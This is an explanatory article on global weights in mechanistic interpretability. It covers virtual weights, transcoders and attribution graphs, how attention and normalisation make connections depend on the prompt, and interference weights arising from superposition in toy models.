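# Global weights in neural network interpretability: when a connection between two components holds across inputs

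## What a global weight is and how it differs from a prompt-specific one

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, the steps by which the network turns an input into an output. The result is usually a diagram of components with readable meanings, where a number on each connection shows how strongly one component raises or lowers another. A global weight is a connection number meant to hold for every input. A prompt-specific weight holds for only one input (for a language model, one prompt) because it depends partly on values the network computed on that input.

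### From a simple network to a transformer

A global weight is easiest to see in a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a neural network in which each neuron multiplies the activations of the previous layer's neurons by weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are fixed after training. Suppose the weight from one neuron to a neuron in the next layer is 0.5. If the first neuron's activation is 2 on one input and 6 on another, it contributes 1 and then 3 to the second neuron's sum. The weight is 0.5 both times, and anyone can look it up without running the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start from this case in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic. They note that the direct influence between neurons in consecutive layers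 equals the weight, while influence between neurons further apart passes through the layers in between.

Language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back to it, and the stream itself does no processing. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

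The MLP layers in a transformer still have fixed weights, but these are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This property is called polysemanticity, and a weight between two such neurons has no single meaning. The standard explanation is superposition: the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

Attention adds a different problem, because each attention head computes a new attention pattern on every prompt. The pattern is a table of how much each position attends to each other position. Elhage and colleagues split a head into two parts that can be studied separately. The QK part is a bilinear map that sets the pattern, and the OV part is a linear map that carries information between positions once the pattern is set. Training fixes the matrices in both parts, but the same head can still attend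 to different positions on different prompts. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", certain heads will attend back to "Sally" and copy it forward. On a text that doesn't mention an aunt, those heads attend elsewhere, and the earlier route no longer carries that influence.

Researchers find most human-readable components after training, rather than building them into the model, so the model's parameters include no entry for "the weight from the Polish surname feature to the family history feature". Researchers have to derive that weight by multiplying together the matrices on the linear path between the two components. The result is a virtual weight, a term from Elhage and colleagues, who used it for the implied connections between whole layers.

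### Features, transcoders and the replacement model

A feature here is a direction or unit inside the model that is active on few inputs and usually has a meaning a person can name. One tool for finding features is the transcoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) defines it as a wide, sparsely active layer trained to approximate the output of one of the model's MLP layers from the same input.

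Every transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector is the direction the feature reads from the residual stream. To compute the feature's activation, the transcoder takes the dot product of the encoder vector and the incoming vector, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU. The decoder vector is the direction the feature writes back, in proportion to that activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. The features tend to be interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from a model with 410 million parameters, mixed with features from a rival method and with the labels hidden, and judged 41 interpretable.

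The rival method, the sparse autoencoder, also yields readable features (38 of 50 in the same comparison), but it only reconstructs a layer's activations. A path from an autoencoder feature before an MLP to one after it still runs through the original neurons, which switch on and off with the input, so the strength of the path changes too. A transcoder replaces those neurons. Its own nonlinearity is inside each feature, so only linear steps connect the output of one feature to the input of a later one at the same position. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this property edge invariance in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. The multiplier between two transcoder features stays constant across inputs, while an ordinary MLP allows only a linear approximation that is good for small changes around one input.

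Neurons and transcoder features differ less than this account might suggest. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how distinct each unit's activating examples are. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the examples that activated them most strongly, but worse when the examples came from the whole range of activation. So polysemanticity is largely confined to a neuron's weaker activations. Across 13 public transcoders, nearly half of the features active in late layers were close copies of a single neuron. These results make the choice of components less settled than it was a year or two ago. But neurons in different layers of a transformer, like transcoder features, communicate through the residual stream, so finding the weight between two of them still requires multiplying the weights along the path.

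Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later layer. Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with these features, while leaving attention unchanged, produces a replacement model. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. The replacement model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases, but the gap is still large.

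To study a particular prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model, which is closer to the original. It fixes the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation (rescaling) step at the values the original model computed on that prompt. It also adds an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction falls short, so the outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away. The construction has since become fairly standard. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses it with ordinary transcoders and notes that fixing the attention patterns and denominators makes the direct effect of any node on any other exact.

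### An edge in an attribution graph, and a weight that outlasts the prompt

A local replacement model produces an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on it, the error terms and the candidate outputs, and its edges are the direct effects between them. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In the graph for this prompt, one route runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote the names of sports in general, and another runs from features for Michael Jordan through features for basketball. The Michael Jordan features also have direct edges to the output "basketball".

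Each edge that starts at a feature is a product:

edge = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

The activation depends on the prompt, and the weight may too, though this is easier to overlook. The direct edges from Michael Jordan to "basketball" run entirely through attention heads, which carry the information from the name to the end of the sentence. The attention pattern on this particular sentence is therefore one of the factors in the weight.

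Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Take a source feature with activation 2 on prompt A and 4 on prompt B, and two connections that lead out of it, each with a fixed factor of 0.5. One stays at the same token position and uses only the residual stream. The other goes to a later position through an attention head, which attends to the source with strength 0.8 on prompt A and 0.1 on prompt B. (The example leaves normalisation out.)

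| Connection | Prompt | Source activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream only | A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Residual stream only | B | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Through an attention head | A | 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Through an attention head | B | 4 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.2 |

The edge along the residual stream doubles because the activation doubles, so its weight of 0.5 is a candidate for a global weight. The edge through the attention head shrinks to a quarter of its size even though the source is twice as active. A reader who saw only the graph for prompt A would find two edges of similar size and could not tell which connection would hold on another prompt.

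Global weights also cover more than an attribution graph, which by default contains only features that were active on its prompt. A table of global weights has an entry for every pair of features with a path between them, including pairs that no text has ever activated together. This helps when the important fact about a prompt is that one feature kept another inactive, because the graph would leave out the suppressed feature. However, the table is enormous, and much of it may be irrelevant.

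### What researchers want from global weights

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the limits of studying a single prompt. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, and on some inputs the Polish surname feature might be active while the later one is not. Testing more prompts would help, but no number of them would show that every cause has been found.

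In principle, a global description would let one look up what a feature responds to. This already works in a small case. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives a list of how much each token would directly contribute to the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" at the top. They could guess from this list, without choosing any prompt, that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

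The larger hope is to explain a whole model with global weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, compare this to reading a program's source code, which covers every run, instead of stepping through one execution at a time. For Ameisen and colleagues, the "North Star" of research on circuits (the subnetworks behind particular behaviours) is an object with "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They write that their own work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph". They had some success with global weights, but found most of the global connections between features hard to understand.

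According to Turner and colleagues, researchers originally moved from global weights to single prompts to avoid interference weights, which are virtual weights that arise from overlapping directions and do nothing useful for the model. Whether researchers can now return to global weights depends on four questions, and a given weight can do well on one and badly on another.

1. **Is the multiplier the same on every input?** This is the only one of the four that mathematics can settle without data, and the answer depends on the path between the two components.

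2. **Does the connection ever come into play on real data?** Millions of features share one residual stream, so practically all of them have some weight between them. If the target is never active when the source is, a positive weight between them can be large and perfectly constant and still have no bearing on anything the model does.

3. **Does it affect the output, and for the better?** Other paths may outvote a connection that is active all the time. A connection that does change the output may push it towards the wrong token. Turner and colleagues measure these separately, first how far a weight moves the model's predictions, and then whether the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) goes up or down when they remove it.

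4. **Does it hold in the original model as well as in the replacement model?** Global weights between transcoder features are, strictly, weights of the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no reconstruction error at all on its training data could have learned a different function from the original's, and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Their term for the property one would want is mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the replacement model works by the same internal steps as the original, and they could only check for it after the fact, by perturbing features and comparing the effects.

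## What linear algebra guarantees and where the guarantee stops

The multiplier along a path between two components is constant if every step is a fixed matrix, but it can change with the input if the model computes any of the steps from the prompt. Most pairs of features have both kinds of path between them, so the constant describes only part of one feature's influence on the other.

### Multiplying through the residual stream

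Elhage and colleagues start with the smallest case, a transformer with no layers. An embedding matrix E turns the current token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix U turns that vector into logits. The product UE is a table with one number for each pair of tokens, showing how much the first raises or lowers the second's logit as the next token. This table is the whole model, so it holds on every input. At best, it can approximate how likely each token is to follow the current one. Larger transformers also contain this product, which describes how a token affects the output without passing through any layer. In those models, it often seems to represent word pairs that no general rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

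The same multiplication works between layers. Suppose an early layer has internal activations u. It adds the vector W_out u to the residual stream, and a later layer reads the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix W_in. Because the stream is a sum, the later layer receives

W_in (W_out u + everything else) = (W_in W_out) u + W_in (everything else)

The matrix in front of u, W_in W_out, is the virtual weight matrix between the two layers, and it doesn't depend on the text. The layers in between only add to the residual stream, so they can't change this matrix, but they can cancel its effect. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space in the stream by reading information from it and writing back the negative. This cancellation happens along a separate path with its own weights, so W_in W_out is the same whether or not it occurs.

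Virtual weights also have an advantage over the stream's coordinates, which mean nothing individually. If we rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the coordinates would change but the model would behave identically. The virtual weights would also stay the same, because the rotation cancels inside W_in W_out.

To get from layers to features, take one column of the earlier output matrix and one row of the later input matrix. With transcoders, these are the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, and their dot product is the virtual weight. Dunefsky and colleagues derive this from the target's side. They assume that the target is active, so that its ReLU lets the value through, and set the bias aside. They then write the stream as the sum of everything earlier components have added, and replace the earlier MLP's output with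 the transcoder's, which is a sum of decoder vectors multiplied by their activations. The term for a single source feature is

contribution = source activation × (source decoder · target encoder)

Dunefsky and colleagues call the first factor input-dependent and the second input-invariant. The replacement step is only as accurate as the transcoder, so the equation is approximate for the original MLP.

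A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the target picks up all the writes that reach the stream before it reads. For a source in layer s and a target in a later layer t, Ameisen and colleagues define

virtual weight = (sum of the source's decoders for layers s to t − 1) · (target's encoder)

The sum stops at t − 1 because a feature in layer t reads the input to that layer's MLP, before the source adds anything to the MLP's output. The source's contribution along the residual stream is always its activation times this one fixed number, the virtual weight, which is why Ameisen and colleagues count virtual weights as a simple form of global weight.

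### A worked example

Take a residual stream with three dimensions. A source feature in layer 3 writes (1, 0, 2) to layer 3 and (0, 1, 1) to layer 4, and a target in layer 5 reads with the encoder vector (0.5, −1, 1). The decoders add up to (1, 1, 3), so the virtual weight is

0.5 × 1 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 2.5

If the source's activation is 0.4, it adds (0.4, 0.4, 1.2) to the stream, and the target receives 0.2 − 0.4 + 1.2 = 1. If the activation is 2, the source adds (2, 2, 6) and the target receives 5. In both cases, the target receives 2.5 times the source's activation. All of that 2.5 comes from the write to layer 3. The write to layer 4 contributes −1 + 1 = 0, even though it overlaps with two of the three directions the target reads.

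Suppose layer 5 also has an attention head whose OV matrix keeps the third coordinate and sets the other two to zero. Attention usually runs before the MLP within a layer, so the head can still affect the target. (In the Pythia models, which Dunefsky and colleagues also study, the two run in parallel, so this head could not.) The OV matrix turns (1, 1, 3) into (0, 0, 3), and the target's encoder turns that into 3. Like the 2.5, this 3 is the same for every input, but the head multiplies it by the attention weight from the target's position to the source's, which depends on the input.

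At attention 0.1 the multiplier is 0.3, and at attention 0.6 it is 1.8. A source with activation 2 therefore sends 0.6 through the head on one prompt and 3.6 on the other. If the two features are at the same token position, the residual path, with a virtual weight of 2.5, adds 5 in both cases, for totals of 5.6 and 8.6. If the source is at an earlier position, only the head contributes, because the residual stream doesn't carry anything between positions.

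### What stays fixed on each kind of path

Ameisen and colleagues sort the ways one CLT feature can influence another into three kinds of path.

| Kind of path | Route | Fixed | Changes with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-direct | Straight along the residual stream | Decoders and encoder, so the whole multiplier | Source activation |
| Attention-direct | Through one or more attention heads | Decoders, OV matrices and encoder | Source activation and attention patterns |
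| Indirect | Through other CLT features | The weight of each single residual step | Source activation, any attention on the way, and whether the features in between are active |

An edge in an attribution graph is the sum of the residual-direct and attention-direct contributions. Indirect influence shows up as a chain of several edges.

An attention-direct path can pass through several heads in a row. Each step either leaves the vector unchanged, through the residual connection, or multiplies it by one head's OV matrix and attention weight. The OV matrices multiply into one fixed matrix, and the attention weights multiply into a number that scales it, so two heads with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.5 scale it by 0.3. Elhage and colleagues treat such a pair of heads as a virtual attention head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix.

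This suggests a fuller kind of global weight, a list with one number for the residual path and one for each head. Elhage and colleagues compare the list to the weights of a convolutional network, common in image recognition, where two neurons have a separate weight for each relative position. The comparison is exact for a head that always attends to the same relative position, such as the previous token, because its attention factor never changes and the weight through it is as constant as the residual one. Where other heads attend depends on content, so the list gives the weight that applies if they attend to a token, but not which inputs make them do so.

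Dunefsky and colleagues compute the entries of this list by multiplying the target's encoder vector by the transpose of the head's OV matrix, which pulls the vector back through the head. In the worked example this gives (0, 0, 1), whose dot product with (1, 1, 3) is again 3. The pulled-back vector works like an encoder vector, so its dot products with every token embedding, or with every earlier decoder vector, show what would activate the target if the head attended to it. They use this method in their case studies of GPT-2 small.

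Listing every path between two features is impractical when they are many layers apart. With five layers in between and 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer (one of the heads or the residual connection), which gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, paths. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran into this exponential growth in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* when they tried to determine which heads were responsible for an edge.

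Ge and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small of a connection with fixed weights whose effect changes as the text goes on. One early feature is active inside square brackets. It gets most of its input from a feature for the opening bracket, and on average 84% of that input comes through a single attention head. The OV product for the pair is fixed, but the head attends strongly to the bracket just after it opens and more weakly later in the sentence, so a nearby bracket activates the feature more than a distant one. A feature for the closing bracket reduces its activation through the same head. On a token that came after one closing bracket but was still inside an outer pair, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the final activation, and negative contributions cancelled the excess.

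Ge and colleagues call the structure that makes this accounting possible a linear computation graph. It resembles an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns, and each node sums its inputs and applies a ReLU. On any one input, the activation of any node equals the sum of the contributions from the nodes at the start of the graph. Across inputs, single-step effects stay linear, but Ge and colleagues note that effects over two or more steps need not be linear, because an inactive feature passes nothing on.

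If a source feeds a middle feature with weight 2, and the middle feature feeds a target with weight 1.5, multiplying the weights suggests an indirect weight of 3. But if the middle feature has a bias of −1, a source activation of 0.4 brings it to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so it stays off and the target receives nothing. A source activation of 2 brings it to 4 − 1 = 3, so the target receives 4.5, or 2.25 per unit of source activation. The indirect multiplier is therefore 0 on the first input and 2.25 on the second, and it never reaches 3 on any input.

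For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues measure indirect influence one prompt at a time. They take the absolute value of every edge in the attribution graph, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and call the resulting matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + … covers paths of every length and equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. Its entries rank the nodes on that prompt, but they have lost their signs and can't serve as weights for another prompt.

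Which influences count as direct also depends on the dictionary of features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement model built from ordinary transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapses them into features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers, which replaces a chain of gated steps with one fixed sum of decoders. On a similar prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with CLTs, against 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. A CLT therefore describes more of the model's behaviour with constant weights. But if the original model computes in seven steps, and something else could interrupt any of them, the constant weight describes a shortcut that exists only in the CLT.

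### The constant stops at the threshold

Even on a residual-direct path, the constant applies to the target's pre-activation, the sum the target computes before its nonlinearity. Ameisen and colleagues use a JumpReLU, which outputs the pre-activation if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Suppose the target from the worked example has a threshold of 3.

| Source activation | Contribution (weight 2.5) | Other inputs | Pre-activation | Target activation | Drop in target without the source |
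|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The weight is 2.5 in every row. In the second row, removing the source lowers the target's activation by 6, which is more than the source's contribution of 5, because the remaining input of 1 is below the threshold. In the third row, the source is just as active, but removing it doesn't change the target's activation. Predicting the target's activation therefore requires the other inputs as well as the weight.

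Ge and colleagues conclude from edge invariance that if a feature's main contributor is active again on a new input, one can largely expect the feature to be active again too, unless new features with negative edges oppose it. The algebra does not justify this expectation on its own, because the contributor may be weaker on the new input, or the smaller positive inputs that helped push the feature over its threshold may be missing. How often the expectation holds has to be measured.

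Linear algebra limits what a feature can detect even when the feature has a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that adds up information about two numbers. Its pre-activation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant, so the values for 1+4 and 2+3 must have the same total as the values for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too. A feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step from features for the separate numbers, since it would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4. The model needs an intermediate layer of features, and Ameisen and colleagues found such features, which respond to particular combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The argument assumes that attention and normalisation affect the four sums in the same way.

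### Normalisation, and where the encoder reads

Most transformers rescale the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. In layer normalisation, the version Elhage and colleagues discuss, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned bias. Every step except the division is the same on every input, and one can fold these steps into the matrices on either side. The divisor is a single number that depends on everything in the stream at that moment.

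Whether normalisation affects a virtual weight depends on whether the encoder reads the vector before or after it. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on the vector after layer normalisation, so the contribution to a target is the source activation times the virtual weight, divided by the current denominator. They treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after the step, and they cite earlier work that found this approximation reasonable. Ameisen and colleagues define the CLT encoder as acting on the residual stream directly, so no denominator enters the residual-direct product and the virtual weight is an exact constant. Attention-direct paths still involve denominators because heads normally read a rescaled stream, which is partly why the local replacement model has to freeze the denominators for each prompt.

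Where there is a denominator, it is positive, so it can't turn an excitatory weight into an inhibitory one. All the inputs to one target at one position share it, so it doesn't change their ranking either. But it doesn't rescale the target's bias, so it can change whether the target is active. Suppose the inputs to a ReLU feature add up to 6 before division and its bias is −2. With a denominator of 2, the pre-activation is 6/2 − 2 = 1 and the feature is active. With a denominator of 4, it is 6/4 − 2 = −0.5 and the feature is inactive, even though the source activations and virtual weights are the same.

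Comparisons between targets in different layers are less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues cite a finding by Heimersheim and Turner that the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in several families of models, and they see the same in their 18-layer model. Old information stays in the stream, but normalisation divides it by larger and larger numbers. If the encoders read after normalisation, two equal virtual weights from one source to targets in layers 5 and 15 can therefore represent quite different effects. Elhage and colleagues warn of the same problem for paths that pass through different sets of layers.

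### Attention scores depend on pairs of features

In the worked example the attention strengths of 0.1 and 0.6 came from nowhere. The model computes them with the head's QK part, which has fixed weights as well, but these weights don't run from one source to one target. A head scores a possible connection by combining two vectors, one from the position that is looking (the query side) and one from the position it might attend to (the key side). If each vector is a sum of features, then apart from biases and reconstruction errors

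score = sum over all pairs of (query feature activation × key feature activation × fixed coefficient)

where the coefficient for a pair is the query feature's decoder times the QK matrix times the key feature's decoder. Ge and colleagues set out this expansion in 2024. The coefficient is constant, like a virtual weight, but a feature on one side has no effect by itself: doubling "Aunt" on the query side doubles its contribution only if something on the key side matches it. The number of coefficients also grows with the square of the number of features, separately for each head.

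Ge and colleagues used the expansion to explain how GPT-2 small repeats "WebM". At the second "Web", an attention head attends to the first "M" and copies it forward. Through the OV matrix, a feature for "M" supplies 35% of the activation of the feature that predicts a capital letter. The head attends to that "M" because a "Web" feature on the query side matches a feature on the key side for "the previous token was Web". An attribution graph with frozen attention would include the copying but omit this match.

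Kamath and colleagues built this expansion into attribution graphs, calling it QK attributions, and added head loadings, which divide each edge among the heads that carry it. To avoid the exponential number of routes, they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans at most one layer of attention. But their features no longer replace the MLP neurons, so one feature's effect on another through an MLP is no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting attributions may be highly specific to one prompt. A researcher can currently get constant weights across the MLPs or a tractable account of which heads did what, but has trouble getting both from the same set of features.

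Kamath and colleagues' most useful case for global weights is a pair of prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. One asks whether a banana is yellow and the other whether it is red. The model answers "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. In both cases the decisive edges start from fairly similar features on the word "banana", but they activate a feature for plausible properties in the first case and one for discordant statements in the second. Different heads carry these edges. One group attends to "banana" when the colour on the query side fits, and another when it doesn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one, only in the query-side input to these heads, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads separated "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

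A table of OV weights would list constant connections from "banana" to both plausible properties and discordant statements, but it would not show which one applies. That depends on a third feature, the colour, and a weight between two features cannot represent that dependence.

QK attributions don't complete the explanation either. They account for each position's attention score, but the model then applies a softmax, which divides a fixed total of attention among the positions. If there are only two positions, one with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention when the other has a score of 0, 50% when the other has 2, and 12% when the other has 4. Explaining why a head attended to one position may therefore require explaining why it didn't attend to others, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for those inhibitory effects by hand. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding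 word order, also make the QK transformation depend on position, so the coefficient for a pair of features varies with where the two tokens are.

Heads also seem to compensate for one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the "Aunt Sally" text with "Sally" partly because features for the name of an aunt or uncle attract attention to that word. To prevent this completion, Kamath and colleagues had to suppress those features in the input to somewhere between 3% and 10% of the heads. The model then offered generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, suppressing the features for fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts. If so, the effect of removing a connection depends on how the rest of the model responds, which no fixed product of matrices includes.

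### Constant weights that do nothing

A global weight of this kind must be constant across inputs, but that condition is very easy to satisfy. The dot product of a decoder vector and a later encoder vector is nonzero unless the two are exactly perpendicular.

The transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small have 24,576 features each, 32 times the 768 dimensions of the model's residual stream. About 604 million virtual weights connect the features of one layer to those of a later one, but the decoder and encoder vectors that produce them contain only about 38 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each weight separately, because turning a decoder vector towards one useful target also changes that source's weights to thousands of other targets. Training also doesn't optimize these weights directly. The loss for each transcoder measures how well it reproduces its own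 MLP and how active its features are, and has no term for the weights between layers.

The derivation also doesn't require the two features ever to be active together. In the worked example, suppose other features lower the target's input by 10 whenever the source is active, and the source's activation never goes above 2. With a weight of 2.5, the source adds at most 5, which is too little to activate the target.

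A constant weight that does affect the output can also make it worse. Elhage and colleagues found cases of this in one-layer attention-only models, where they could multiply out every path from token to token. A head's QK part links an earlier word to the current one, and its OV part links the earlier word to the next one, but neither part depends on all three words together. A head that uses "keep" to promote both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

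## Toy models in which the right weights are known

Nobody knows the correct weights between the features of GPT-2 small, so nobody can check its virtual weights against them. In a toy model, researchers choose the features and the computation before training, so they know which connections the network needs. Training also produces connections the network doesn't need, and the smallest toy models are simple enough for researchers to see why.

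### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then recover it. Each number is the activation of one feature, which is zero on most inputs and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W turns the list x into a shorter vector, the transpose of W expands it again, and the network adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

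output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between these directions, so WᵀW contains every virtual weight from input features to output features. Its diagonal entries copy each feature to itself. The other entries connect different features, which the task doesn't require.

If the features are active often, training produces a network that stores only as many features as it has dimensions. If they are rarely active, it stores more, in directions that overlap. With five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and only two dimensions to hold them, the directions form a regular pentagon. Label them A to E in order around the pentagon, and suppose each has length 1. Neighbours are 72° apart, which gives them a weight of cos 72° = 0.309. The other pairs are 144° apart and have a weight of −0.809.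 The weights into A from A, B, C, D and E are therefore

(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

The data generator activates the features independently, so B's activation doesn't help predict A's. The weight of 0.309 between them comes entirely from fitting five directions into a plane, which can contain only two perpendicular ones. This weight is the same on every input, so it passes the test for a constant weight.

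The network can still recover most inputs, because the ReLU removes negative values and a negative bias removes small positive ones. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to cancel the effect of one fully active neighbour.

| Active features (each at 1) | Sum for A | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.309 − 0.309 = 0 | B at 0.691 |
| A and B | 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1 | A and B at 1 |
| B and E | 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 | A at 0.309 |

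In the last row, A is the only feature in the output even though it is inactive in the input. B and E are active, but they push each other below zero (1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118). Their directions add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly along A. If A alone were active at 0.618, the result would be the same, so no method of reading the vector could distinguish the two inputs.

This failure adds little to the average error because it is rare. B and E are both active on one input in 400, and A fires wrongly only if their activations add up to more than 1, which happens on about half of those inputs. Elhage and colleagues explain superposition as a trade-off between this kind of error and the benefit of representing more features. As features become sparser, more inputs have at most one active feature, and on those inputs the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it causes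 no error. The trained networks also make up for the bias by lengthening the directions. In the pentagon, multiplying all the weights and the bias by 1.447 raises the output for a fully active lone feature from 0.691 to 1, without changing which features fire.

### How one connection becomes many

Superposition also affects the connections between two layers that each store more features than they have dimensions. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah imagined the "ideal weights" that would connect the features if each had its own dimension. On his account, compressing both layers makes each observed weight a sum over all the ideal weights, each counted in proportion to how much its source and target overlap with the two features that the observed weight connects.

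Suppose that each layer stores five features in a pentagon and that the task needs only one connection, with an ideal weight of 1 from A in the first layer to P in the second. The compressed layers then have 25 virtual weights, none of which is zero. A has a weight of 0.309 to each of P's neighbours and −0.809 to each of the two features opposite P. The two features opposite A each have a weight of −0.809 × −0.809 = 0.654 to each of the two features opposite P. These four weights are the largest positive ones after the real connection, although they join features that are not part of it.

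### Two patterns from a language model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found signs of interference weights in a one-layer transformer, two years before anyone reproduced them in a toy model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the transformer's 512 MLP neurons into 4,096 features. For each feature, they computed the direct weight to every next token by multiplying the weights along the path to the logits.

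A feature that responds to Arabic script had weights clustered around zero for most of the vocabulary, and a small separate group of high weights for Arabic characters and the bytes that encode them. The weights of a Hebrew feature were distributed in the same way. The high weights made sense, but the broad cluster around zero seemed to have no pattern.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer on the same data with a different random seed. It had a matching Arabic feature, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the first feature's. The two features' output weights matched less well. On a scatter plot of one model's weights against the other's, the Arabic tokens clustered at the top right, while most other tokens formed a cloud with little correlation. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the cloud was "weight interference", and that training would set those weights to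 zero if superposition allowed it.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested whether superposition alone could produce these patterns. They reused the 2022 toy model but treated it as a circuit instead of a way to store features. Its task is to copy each input feature to the matching output, so it should implement the identity, with a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. The network's actual weights between features are the entries of WᵀW. Because the right weights are known, any difference between them and WᵀW must be a by-product of compression.

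The first network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. It has 10,000 virtual weights, but only the 100 on the diagonal would be nonzero if it computed the identity exactly. Some interference is unavoidable with more features than dimensions. If all 100 directions have length 1, the squares of the virtual weights must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal contributes 100, so the squares of the other 9,900 weights must add up to at least 400, which gives those weights a typical size of at least about 0.2.

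A histogram of the weights looked much like the one for the Hebrew feature. Olah and colleagues showed which weights were real by colouring the histogram according to how much removing each weight changed the loss. The comparison is inexact because the toy histogram combines the weights of all the features, while the Hebrew one shows a single feature, and because Bricken and colleagues coloured theirs by whether a token was Hebrew rather than by effect on the loss.

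Training the toy model again from a second seed reproduced the scatter plot. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, and the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other. This would be expected if the data determine the real connections and the random starting point determines how the features fit together.

Olah and colleagues stopped training early because the resulting toy models matched the language model better. In fully trained toy models, the real weights agreed perfectly between seeds. The interference weights still differed between seeds but were more regular. In one such run, the histogram had peaks at 72° and 144°, the angles of a pentagon. In another, with much rarer features, the interference weights had no clear geometry but never exceeded a certain size.

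### When real weights are no larger than interference

The base64 feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* suggests that interference weights are not always smaller than real weights, and that researchers therefore can't ignore every weight below some cut-off. Base64 is a way of writing data as strings of ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. Tokens typical of base64 have high output weights from this feature, but they merge gradually into the main cluster.

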